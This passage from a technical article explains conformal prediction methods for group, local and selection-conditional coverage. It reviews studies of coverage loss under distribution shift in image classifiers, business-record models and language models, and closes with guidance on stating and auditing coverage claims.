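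In 2023 Christopher Jung and colleagues proposed a simpler method for overlapping groups, which fits a quantile regression to the calibration scores without including the new case. Its guarantee applies to a single calibrated system, whereas that of Gibbs and colleagues averages over calibration sets. But the guarantee requires assumptions about the score distribution, and the error it permits shrinks slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the sample size. For the example with 11 functions, 10,000 cases and a group that makes up one fifth of the population, the formula gives an error of about 70 percentage points at 95% confidence, ignoring constants.

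Actual errors are much smaller than this, but in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the coverage of plain quantile regression still fell noticeably short of its target when the number of functions was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases. Including the new case in the fit kept coverage close to the target, even for individual calibration sets.

### Calibrating on similar cases

A deployer who has no list of groups might calibrate on the cases most similar to each new input. For a patient aged 50, this could mean using only past patients aged 45 to 55. Leying Guan's localised conformal prediction is a method of this kind that gives cases less weight the further they are from the new input. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) classifies it among the methods that can improve coverage at individual inputs but guarantee only marginal coverage.

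The new patient is always at the centre of the age range, while the calibration patients are spread across it. If errors are unusually large at exactly 50, the new patient's error will tend to exceed the neighbours' errors, so the patients are not exchangeable.

Rohan Hore and Rina Foygel Barber solved this problem in 2023 by choosing the centre at random. A simple version of their method draws the centre uniformly from 45 to 55. If it draws 53, it calibrates on patients aged 48 to 58. Given the centre, the new patient's age has the same distribution as the ages of the calibration patients in that range. The rank argument therefore applies, and coverage given the centre is at least 1 − α.

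With smooth weights, the proof treats the problem as covariate shift. Given the centre, the new input follows the original distribution reweighted by how likely each input was to produce that centre. The deployer knows these weights because they chose the random rule that generates the centre, so likelihood-ratio weighting gives an exact guarantee.

The guarantee averages over everyone who could have drawn 53 as their centre, so it does not promise 90% coverage for people who, like this patient, are 50. Lee and Ren consider it hard to interpret for this reason. The same patient may also get a different interval if the method runs again, because the centre is drawn at random. A narrow range also leaves few cases for calibration. If a tenth of 1,000 past patients fall within it, the threshold depends on 100 of them.

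### Limiting the size of local errors

Lee and Ren propose a guarantee about how miss rates vary across the input space. They define a local miss rate as an average over inputs near some centre, then limit a summary of these rates over randomly chosen centres. Their Lᵏ guarantee is

(average of the k-th power of the local miss rate)^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1, this limits the ordinary average. Larger values of k give more weight to places with high miss rates. If we treat groups A and B as the local areas, their miss rates under one threshold are 5% and 30%. The average is 10%, but for k = 2 the summary is

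√(0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30²) = 14.1%,

so the system does not meet a 10% limit.

To check the limit for k = 2, the method draws a random centre for each pair of calibration cases. The probability that two independent cases near the same centre both miss is the square of the local miss rate, so the method estimates the average of this square from the weighted share of pairs in which both cases miss. It raises the threshold until this share, plus a small correction, is at most α². The guarantee is distribution-free and holds for any sample size, with a normalising factor estimated from the training data.

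The guarantee also limits how common high local miss rates can be. The probability that a random centre has a local miss rate of at least ε is no more than (α/ε)ᵏ. With α = 10%, at most half of all centres can have a miss rate of 20% or more when k = 1, a quarter when k = 2, and an eighth when k = 3.

Higher values of k require far more data because the method has to estimate rarer events. Even if every case counted equally, getting a finite threshold at a 10% limit would take about 100 pairs (200 calibration cases) for k = 2 and 1,000 triples (3,000 cases) for k = 3. Weighting by distance increases these numbers. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most purposes.

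This method still uses one threshold for all inputs, so it cannot widen intervals only where they are too narrow. In the example with normal errors, meeting the 10% limit for k = 2 makes every interval 18% wider. Coverage rises from 95% to 98% in group A, where it was already above 90%, and from 70% to 78% in group B, where it is still well below 90%.

### Better scores

Much of this difficulty arises because scores are distributed differently for different inputs. If the score in the normal example is each error divided by the correct spread for its group, scores have the same distribution in both groups, and a single threshold gives each group 90% coverage. If the model instead underestimates the spread in group B by a fifth, coverage is about 92% in A and 83% in B, still well above the 70% that B had without scaling.

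Conformalized quantile regression has a similar effect if its estimates are accurate, but does not guarantee it.

Lee and Ren illustrated this in a simulation with an 80% coverage target. One input variable ranged evenly from 0 to 10, and the noise was five times as large above 8 as below it. They used 500 training cases and 2,000 calibration cases. Split conformal prediction, using the absolute error of a linear regression as the score, had high miss rates in part of the input space, probably the noisy part. Even with a perfect estimate of the average answer, a single threshold for all inputs would miss about 72% of answers in the noisy part and 7% elsewhere.

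Their own method reduced the miss rates at most inputs by widening the intervals. With a score based on estimated quantiles, split conformal prediction had low miss rates throughout, and the two methods gave similar intervals. Improving the score was therefore enough in this example, but the model only had to learn how the noise varied with one input variable.

A deployer can combine the two approaches by choosing the best available score and then calibrating it for the groups that matter most. Group calibration changes little if the score is already good, but it guarantees coverage for those groups even if the score is poor.

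### People in groups that nobody listed

A guarantee for listed groups can hide low coverage where they overlap. Suppose a clinic lists women, men, younger patients and older patients, and that the four combinations of sex and age are equally common. Coverage could be:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Older | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

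Every listed group has exactly 90% coverage, but half of all patients belong to a combination of groups with only 80% coverage. Adding the four combinations to the list would fix this case, but with many attributes the deployer soon has too little data for the combinations. Some groups also depend on characteristics that nobody recorded.

Guaranteeing coverage for some groups sometimes improves it for related groups that were not listed. Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in US communities, using 650 communities for calibration and 694 for testing, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. They aimed for 90% coverage both overall and after reweighting communities by the share of residents in each of four racial groups. Their method met all of these targets, while split conformal prediction met only the overall one. Coverage also improved in groups they had not listed,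 such as the tenth of communities with the highest share of Black residents. These groups were closely related to the listed reweightings, so the result is weak evidence about groups defined by something else.

For arbitrary unlisted groups, the only distribution-free protection is the cautious one described earlier, a higher overall target with larger sets for everyone.

### Equal coverage and unequal help

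In 2020 Yaniv Romano and colleagues proposed equal coverage across protected groups as a standard of fairness. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether equal coverage leads to fair results when people use prediction sets to make decisions.

They recruited 600 people online and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. Each person did one of three tasks: naming the occupation of someone in a photograph shown for one second, naming the occupation described in a short biography, or identifying the emotion in a voice recording. For each task, 50 people worked without help, and three other groups of 50 saw prediction sets with roughly 90% coverage. One group's sets were made with a single conformal threshold, another's with separate conformal thresholds for each demographic group, and the third's with the average-k method,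 which includes every label above a probability cut-off chosen to give a certain average set size. Each person answered 50 questions after 20 for practice, which gave 30,000 responses in total.

Help here means how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer. The last column below shows the improvement for the group that gained most divided by the improvement for the group that gained least, so 1 means equal help. The groups were age bands for the photograph task, and men and women for the other tasks.

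| Task | Method | Largest coverage difference | Largest difference in labels per set | Inequality of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Separate thresholds | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | One threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Separate thresholds | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
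| Voices | One threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Separate thresholds | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal than a single threshold did, but they made the benefit of the prediction sets less equal. For photographs of older people, sets from a single threshold raised the odds of a correct answer by 8%, while sets from separate thresholds lowered them by 9%. For photographs of younger people, the odds rose by 34% with a single threshold and by 37% with separate thresholds.

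Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. A group on which the model does poorly needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, just as group B needed wider intervals, and a long list of labels helps a person less in choosing one. They therefore recommend equalizing either the average set size across groups or the share of each group's sets that contain a single label.

The evidence that equal coverage is not a sufficient standard is fairly strong, because the results went in the same direction in three different tasks. The evidence for particular groups is weaker, since neither change for photographs of older people was statistically significant. The difference in inequality between methods was not tested for significance.

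The case for equal set size is less settled. On the biographies, the average-k sets were almost the same size for men and women, but the help they gave was the most unequal of the three methods. Equal set sizes can also leave the harder group with more sets that omit the right answer. That may be acceptable when a person makes the final choice and can pick an answer outside the set, but not when a system discards every answer outside it.

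## What has been measured on real models?

Researchers have tested conformal prediction on real models by calibrating on one kind of data, then changing the inputs, the time period or the model's settings and counting how often the prediction sets still contain the right answer. The target was 90% unless stated otherwise.

### Drawings, damaged photographs and rare plants

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, ran early tests of this kind on large image classifiers. They calibrated six networks on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, then applied the same thresholds to other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs gathered by the original procedure, and ImageNet-R has drawings, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-A has photographs that people recognise but a standard network,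 ResNet-50, gets wrong. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other damage to the original photographs.

Several scores have been compared on real models. The simplest produces a set of every label whose probability is above a fixed threshold. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) ranks the labels from most to least probable and scores each one by adding its probability to those of all labels ranked above it. A regularised version, RAPS, adds a penalty for low-ranked labels to keep the sets small.

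The table shows coverage for one of the larger networks, ViT-B, with the average number of labels per set in brackets:

| Images | Top answer correct | Fixed probability | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 85% | 90.0% (1.2) | 90.0% (4.6) | 89.9% (1.5) |
| New photographs (V2) | 74% | 80.5% (1.2) | 87.7% (9.1) | 84.3% (1.9) |
| Renditions (R) | 57% | 58.1% (1.0) | 83.6% (27.5) | 67.9% (3.2) |
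| Hard photographs (A) | 43% | 48.6% (1.2) | 80.3% (16.4) | 63.6% (3.1) |
| Altered contrast (C) | 65% | 68.2% (1.0) | 91.3% (82.5) | 79.4% (3.2) |

Exchangeability failed in every row after the first. Even on ImageNet-V2, whose makers tried to reproduce the original collection, coverage fell by almost ten points with the simplest score. Most of these changes are close to covariate shift, since a drawing of a dog is still labeled "dog". But likelihood-ratio weights would help little, because the calibration photographs include almost no drawings to weight more heavily.

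The contrast row shows that the same shift can lower coverage with one score and raise it with another. The effect was stronger for another network, DeiT-B. With altered contrast, its APS coverage rose from 90% to 98.4%, while its coverage with the fixed probability fell to 76.5%. This is probably because the network spread its probability over more labels. Fewer labels then exceed a fixed probability, but APS has to include more labels to reach the same total. The average APS set grew from 12 labels to 216.

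Kasa and Taylor also tested PlantNet-300k, a collection with over 1,000 plant species, most of them rare. There was no shift, and overall coverage was 90%. But with the simplest score, average coverage was only 46–54% when each species counted equally. This can happen without any assumption failing, because the guarantee is only marginal. Setting a separate threshold for each species raised this average to 66–75%. With APS, separate thresholds raised it above 95%, but the sets then contained 330–690 species on average.

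### Average coverage of 86%, worst class near zero

Zero-shot vision-language models are newer image classifiers that can work without training on a fixed list of classes. They compare an image with short texts such as "a photo of a flamingo" and pick the best match. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested three families of these models: CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They calibrated with APS on half of the ImageNet validation photographs and averaged the results over ten random splits.

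On ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of 1,000 classes, average coverage was about 86% for all three models. A deployer might accept a loss of four points. But the sets for the worst class never contained the right label, and 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%. In a system with true coverage of 90% in every class, chance would put almost no class that low. (The share of classes below 90% is less informative. It was 41% to 44%, but with 50 images per class, chance alone would put about 38% there.)

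Average coverage hid these failures because it depended heavily on the images the models recognised. The set contained the right label 97% to 99% of the time when the model's top answer was correct, but 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Classes the models rarely recognised in sketches therefore had low coverage.

A deployer could not have identified these classes from the photographs. A class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but below 0.2 with accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs.

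Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs, with these results for CLIP:

| Method | Data needed from the sketches | Average coverage | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Separate thresholds from photographs | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Thresholds for clusters of classes | none | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Scores realigned with the new images (Conf-OT) | unlabelled images | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
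| Separate thresholds from sketches | labels for every class | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Setting a separate threshold for each class using photographs raised the worst class's coverage on photographs from about 20% to over 50%. These thresholds did not transfer to sketches because mostly different classes needed high thresholds there. Raising the overall target to 99.9% did not solve the problem either, as the worst class reached only 31% coverage and the average set contained 453 labels.

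The 75% in the last row is weak evidence of any remaining shortfall, because with 1,000 classes and 50 test images each, the lowest observed coverage would be about 75% even if every class had true coverage of 90%. But this repair needs many labelled examples. With five or fewer per class, every prediction set contained all 1,000 classes. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage for the worst class was about 53%. Much of this result is explained by the small number of calibration examples per class. With 15 examples, a class's coverage follows a Beta(15, 1) distribution, and the lowest of 1,000 such values is usually a little above 60%, even before accounting for chance variation in the test.

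Larger models still had classes with low coverage. SigLIP's accuracy on sketches rose from 66% to 73% between its smallest and largest versions, but about a tenth of classes stayed below 70% coverage.

Coverage can also differ between classes without any shift. On Stanford Cars, a dataset with 196 classes of car, CLIP had 90% coverage overall but 18% for the worst class. The two more accurate models had much smaller gaps between classes.

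With zero-shot models, a deployer can also add new class names after calibration. Sharma and Dutta calibrated with 250 classes and then added 750 others, without adding any images of the new classes. Coverage fell from 90% to about 79% with the fixed probability cutoff, because some of the probability shifted from the correct label to the new ones. With APS, coverage fell by less than four percentage points.

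### One pandemic, eight different losses

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied models that fill in missing entries, such as the payment terms of an order, in a supply-chain dataset of business records. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, calibrated them with APS on records from the first part of the period from February to July 2020, and tested them on records from the rest of that period and from after July. Each figure is an average over 50 training runs with different random seeds.

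| Entry to predict | Possible answers | Top feature's share of importance | Coverage, February to July | Coverage, after July | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 459 | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
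| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 29% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 24% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |

The same disruption affected all eight tasks, but their losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. Exchangeability failed because the records came from different periods. The study does not show how much of the change was in the orders and how much was in how companies handled them.

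Coverage also varied widely between training runs. For the shipping point, it averaged 73%, but half of the runs reached about 90% or more. A deployer who trained one model could have lost almost no coverage or a great deal.

Lee proposes the third column as a warning sign that a deployer can compute before deployment. It uses SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the input features according to how much each feature contributed. A model that relies mainly on one feature is vulnerable if that feature changes. In an idealised version, the probability of each label is

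C × (a part that depends only on the top feature) + (1 − C) × (a part that depends on the others),

where C is the top feature's share. If new values of the top feature make the first part give the right label no probability, that label can have a probability of at most 1 − C.

The rank correlation between the share and the loss was 0.83 across the original eight tasks, and 0.85 across 16 after Lee added eight datasets from other fields. Among the original tasks, a cut-off of 40% flagged all four that lost more than 15 points, but also the sales office, which lost almost nothing. Lee chose the cut-off using these same eight tasks. Among the added datasets, it flagged one of the two with large losses and raised no false alarms, but four of the eight had no real shift, so they were easy to classify as safe.

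The sign did not work well for other kinds of model. Across the eight supply-chain tasks, its correlation with the loss was 0.43 for neural networks and 0.30 for random forests. Lee suggests that neural networks can fail because they are sensitive to many features at once, which the share of a single feature would not reveal.

In two of the worst tasks, the main feature was the sales document number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both the training and test periods. This lack of overlap alone probably does not explain the failures, because document numbers would be new in any later period. When Lee trained on data from 2018 and tested on data from late 2019, before the pandemic, no task lost more than two points.

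Common monitoring methods would not have separated the severe cases from the mild ones. Standard tests for a change in the data detected a shift in all eight tasks, and the size of the shift was almost unrelated to the loss. In the three worst tasks, the models' predictions became more confident after July.

Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its error level after each true answer arrives, recovered much of the lost coverage. It raised coverage by 48 percentage points for shipping conditions, 60 for payment terms and 72 for the sales group. But the prediction sets then contained about 30% of the possible answers for shipping conditions (14 of 45) and 74% to 89% for the sales group (at least 340 of 459). Retraining every three months raised coverage for shipping conditions by 19 points in a single run, but only from 0% to 2% for the sales group.

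### The same model with different settings

Coverage can also fall when the questions and the trained model stay the same but a company changes how it runs the model, as companies often do with language models. It may quantize the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory, or change the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before the software turns them into probabilities. Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly across the possible answers, so the leading answer gets less.

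Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at temperature 1. These become 42%, 32% and 26% at temperature 2, and 66%, 24% and 11% at temperature 0.5. If a deployer calibrates at temperature 2 and gets a rule that includes every answer above 25%, the prediction set contains all three answers at temperature 2 but only the first at temperature 0.5. The order of the answers stays the same, but the scores at temperature 0.5 are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores.

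Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect in eight language models with up to about seven billion parameters. They tested 12 settings, combining three levels of quantization with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The score was one minus the probability of the answer. In the main test, they calibrated every model under each of the 12 settings and deployed it with 4-bit quantization at temperature 0.5.

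The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options), CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five), DBPedia-14 (sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories) and MobileActions (choosing a phone function for a request). These are averages over the eight models:

| Benchmark | Same setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst | All settings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
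| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 89.8% |

The averages don't show how much coverage differed between models. On DBPedia-14, average coverage under the other settings ranged from 79.5% for one version of Qwen2.5 to 94.6% for a larger version. When Doula and Mühlhäuser instead averaged over all four deployment temperatures, coverage on this benchmark under the worst calibration setting was 22% for one model and 89% for another.

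The paper offers no rule for predicting which changes will do harm, but its detailed results suggest one. In the main test, average coverage was higher under the other settings than under the matching one in only five of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. In all five, the prediction sets under the matching setting contained about one label or fewer on average. In these cases the model's top answer is usually right, and lowering the temperature raises that answer's probability, so more right answers pass the threshold. On hard questions the right answer is often not the top one, and a lower temperature then usually reduces the right answer's probability. This would explain why coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro and hardly changed on MobileActions.

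Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that quantization and temperature can each cause a loss on their own. Their averages show this less clearly for quantization because, for any deployment setting, nine of the 11 mismatched calibration settings differ in temperature.

If the deployer knows the new setting, rescoring the stored calibration questions is enough, as after a change of model. For an unknown setting, Doula and Mühlhäuser tested two more cautious methods. One calibrates separately under every setting and uses the highest threshold, which guarantees 90% coverage under each setting on the list. The other proceeds in two stages:

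1. It computes a threshold for each setting with a 95% target.
2. For a new question, it notes how many answers each threshold would admit. From these numbers it finds a group of plausible settings that contains the true one with 95% probability.
3. It uses the highest threshold in that group.

With two error rates of 5%, the combined error rate is at most 10%. On MMLU-Pro, the highest threshold gave about 92% coverage with 7.5 options per set, and the two-stage method gave 97% with 8.6. The highest threshold added few options because the matched sets already contained 7.1. It would probably add more at a higher deployment temperature, where the matching threshold is often lower.

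The set size of 7.1 options also shows how little the models knew about these questions, since even a correctly calibrated 90% set ruled out only two or three of the ten or so options.

### Removing doubtful claims from generated text

A language model that writes a paragraph has no short list of possible answers from which to form a set. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024 to use conformal prediction to delete claims instead. The method, called conformal factuality filtering, works as follows:

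1. Split each answer into separate claims and give every claim a confidence score.
2. For each calibration question, use labels of true and false claims to find the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true.
3. Sort these n cut-offs and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest.
4. For a new question, delete all claims that score no higher than this cut-off.

Suppose a biography contains true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and a false claim with a score of 0.6. Its cut-off is 0.6, which removes the false claim and the true claim that scored 0.4. Each question has one cut-off, so the usual rank argument applies. If the questions and their answers are exchangeable, the remaining claims are all true with probability at least 1 − α.

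An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success, and a filter that deletes everything meets any target.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives a reference text along with the question. They used biographies, mathematics problems and questions from a search engine, and assumed that the reference text always contained enough information to answer. In one test, they calibrated the filter on claims from either GPT-4 or the smaller model whose output they were filtering.

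With the GPT-4 claims, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was large on mathematics. Some scores based on entailment, which measure whether the reference text supports a claim, gave more reliable results with Qwen3-4B, but this came from filtering out many true claims. The advantage was not consistent across two other models.

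The researchers also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims rose. An answer is no longer fully correct if even one false claim passes the filter. If each false claim independently had a 10% chance of passing, an answer with five of them would still contain at least one after filtering 41% of the time. The test was severe because another model wrote the false claims to resemble errors that the filtered model might make.

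Adding false claims to the calibration answers brought the results back to the target when the share of false claims was at least as high there as in the test answers. But this raised the cut-off so far that many more answers were left empty. In both experiments, the calibration claims and the new ones were not exchangeable, and more cautious filtering restored reliability only by removing useful text.

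### Reliability that varies by topic

Even without a shift, a filter with one cut-off can be less reliable for some topics than for others. In 2024 John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed this by adapting the fitted thresholds of Gibbs and colleagues so that the cut-off can depend on features of the question. Their method can also lower the guaranteed probability of correctness for difficult questions, where a strict guarantee would require deleting most of the answer.

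A deployer using such a method must choose the relevant groups or shifts beforehand. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider this infeasible for free-form questions and instead estimate likelihood-ratio weights from unlabelled questions. An embedding model turns each question into a list of 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar lists. A classifier trained on these lists then estimates the weights in the usual way.

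With so many input variables, the estimated weight of a new question can be so large that the prediction set includes every answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace that weight with the largest weight among the calibration questions. With this change, the exact guarantee of likelihood-ratio weighting no longer holds. Their theorem extends the bound for fixed weights, so the loss of coverage it allows depends on how much the scores of calibration and new questions differ.

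One study tested 16 open language models on six-option questions from 17 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. It calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary calibration, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. Weighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models and made severe shortfalls less common, but it also made the prediction sets moderately larger. It helped most where ordinary coverage was lowest and changed little where coverage was already adequate.

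Lin and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the method corrects for the shift and does more than enlarge every set. The pattern has another possible explanation. The method places the largest calibration weight at infinity, and this weight's share of the total is

between 1/(n̂ + 1) and 1/(√n̂ + 1),

where n̂ is the effective sample size. For n̂ = 100, the share can be anywhere from 1% to 9%. At 5%, the method uses the weighted 94.7% quantile of the calibration scores instead of the 90% quantile. A larger difference between subjects tends to make the weights less even, which lowers n̂ and raises the threshold. Some of the improvement could therefore come from added caution, even if the weights did not identify the most relevant questions.

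### What separated small losses from large ones

Neither the size of the change in the data nor the size of the change in the scores predicted the loss of coverage well. Lee measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between calibration and test scores in one training run of each supply-chain task. The distance was 0.75 for payment terms and 0.74 for the plant, but their average losses over all runs were 77 and 11 points. For the sales office, the distance was 0.99, close to its maximum, but the loss was 0.1 points. Almost all of its scores had changed, but very few had crossed the threshold, and the exact formula for the loss implies that only these crossings affect coverage.

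Among similar tasks, a simpler measure can track coverage. Sharma and Dutta compared nine versions of their three models on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, using the increase in the median score of the right label. In every case, a larger increase came with lower coverage. The increase was 0.27 for the smallest OpenCLIP model, which had 65% coverage, and 0.01 for the largest SigLIP model, which had 88%. On the renditions of ImageNet-R, the median hardly changed and coverage stayed between 88% and 91%. But this measure, like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, requires labels for the new images.

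The direction of the shift also mattered. Coverage was about 93% when Sharma and Dutta calibrated on sketches and tested on ordinary photographs, but 86% when they did the reverse. Scores for the right label tend to be higher on harder images, so calibrating on them sets a higher threshold. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with clip art and sketches. A deployer can use this effect only with labelled data known to be harder than the new cases, and it protects average coverage, not the coverage of each class.

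## What can a deployer claim, and how can it be checked?

The tests in the previous section changed the period, the images or the model's settings, and a bare claim of "90% coverage" mentions none of these. A defensible claim has to include them. Suppose three clinics use a classifier that sorts skin lesions into eight diagnoses. They could write:

> We calibrated version 2.3 of the classifier, with 8-bit numbers and temperature 1, on 1,000 lesions chosen at random from those our clinics biopsied between January and June 2026. We are 95% confident that its prediction sets contain the biopsy result for at least 90% of lesions from the same population. This rate is an average and can be lower for some kinds of patient. In a separate check of 400 patients over 70, the rate was 88% (95% confidence interval: 84% to 91%). These figures apply to later patients only if their lesions and diagnoses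 resemble those from the calibration period. We check this every three months against new biopsy results.

The claim covers only biopsied lesions. Doctors biopsy the lesions that worry them, so the figures do not cover the moles they leave alone. The clinics name the version and settings because changing either can lower coverage even when the patients stay the same. The 95% confidence requires the raised threshold described earlier, the 916th smallest of 1,000 scores. The assumption about later patients is the weakest part of the claim because no calculation on the old data can confirm it.

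Some researchers already add such caveats. For example, the broader impacts statement in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns about subgroups, distribution shift and finite samples.

### Common overstatements

A common mistake in medicine is to present the guarantee as applying to each patient. Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, called for "personalized measures of uncertainty" and named conformal prediction as a way to get them. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, objected that the method cannot provide this without further assumptions. The set depends on the patient's data, but the 90% describes the whole population. It cannot be the probability that each particular set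 contains the right diagnosis, because an empty set never does and a set of all eight always does.

All four people who wrote the commentary later took a more careful position. In *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), they and a larger group wrote that the guarantee "is only marginal" and described guarantees for specific individuals as a goal that nobody has reached. They did not present this as a reply to Hullman, but they conceded her main point.

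Some recent papers still use the older wording. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, state the marginal guarantee correctly, but then add that the method gives "a confidence bound for each patient". A 2026 paper on lung cancer, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, presents conformal sets as showing how much confidence a prediction deserves "for the individual patient". Each patient does get a set whose size reflects the model's own uncertainty, which can help a doctor decide whom to examine further. But the method doesn't guarantee the probability that a particular patient's set contains the true outcome.

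Hullman also found papers that describe the conformal score as a measure of how unusual a new patient is, as if it could detect a shift. The score only compares a candidate answer with the model's output. A classifier can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data, in which case its top answer gets a low score and the prediction set is small. Other papers cite methods that handle shifts but don't mention the assumptions behind those methods. Even the method of Gibbs and colleagues, which she thinks assumes the least, requires the user to choose a class of shifts in advance.

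Finally, she criticises sceptics who dismiss all conformal methods because the simplest one guarantees only marginal coverage, although there are versions for groups, classes and some shifts. A reader who works with health insurance claims replied that his coverage had stayed very good over long periods, even through Covid. That is one anecdote, but it fits the supply-chain results, in which one task lost almost no coverage.

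### Coverage among the cases a system acts on

A hospital might let a system act alone whenever the prediction set contains a single answer, and send all other cases to a doctor. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases get single-answer sets. At 90% coverage, 100 of the 1,000 sets omit the right answer, and all 100 could be among those 500 without violating the guarantee. The system would then be right in 400 of the 500 cases it handles alone, or 80%, while every set that reaches a doctor contains the right answer.

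If a system acts on a share s of all cases, its miss rate on those cases can be as high as α/s. If s is no larger than α, every action could be wrong. Raising the target to 95% would limit the misses to 50 but enlarge the sets, so fewer cases would have a single answer.

*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug discovery example in which more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only the label "active" were wrong, even though the miscoverage level was 1%. If 1% of all sets were wrong, these sets made up at most about 3% of the total, but they belong to the compounds a chemist would pursue.

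Jin and Ren developed a method that guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α given that a case has been selected:

1. Apply the selection rule to the new cases and take one that it selects.
2. Swap this case with each calibration case in turn and apply the rule again. Keep the calibration cases that the rule would select in the new case's place.
3. Set the threshold in the usual way, using only the scores of the cases kept.

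If the rule depends on the calibration answers, as when it picks single-answer sets, step 2 has to be repeated for each candidate answer. Often the rule doesn't depend on them. Suppose a clinic can follow up 50 of 500 new patients and picks those with the highest predicted risk. The method then keeps only the past patients whose predicted risk is higher than that of every new patient the clinic left out. If past and new patients are alike, about a tenth of the past patients remain, or about 100 of 1,000 calibration cases.

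The proof relies on the new case being exchangeable with the cases kept, given the selection. This requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases before selection, given the inputs of the other new cases. The selection rule must also ignore the order of the calibration cases. The deployer must be able to rerun the rule, so it can't depend on a doctor's unrecorded judgement.

The method corrects the set, which may then contain more than one answer. In the hospital example, many of the 500 sets would need a second answer to reach 90% coverage, and the system could not act alone on those cases. A hospital that wants to know how often the system is right when it acts alone should measure that accuracy directly.

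### How many labels an audit needs

To estimate a coverage rate near 90% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

labelled cases. For 100 separate groups, the total is about 38,000. Overlapping groups can share cases, but a group that makes up 1% of the population still needs about 38,000 randomly chosen cases to supply 384 members.

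Real audits often have far fewer test cases. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers. People with two copies of the APOE4 risk gene had only 45 test visits in one of the two patient cohorts. When this group had its own threshold, the prediction intervals covered 58% of those visits (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%). This estimate is imprecise but clearly below the 95% target. With one threshold for everyone, the intervals covered 96% of the same visits.

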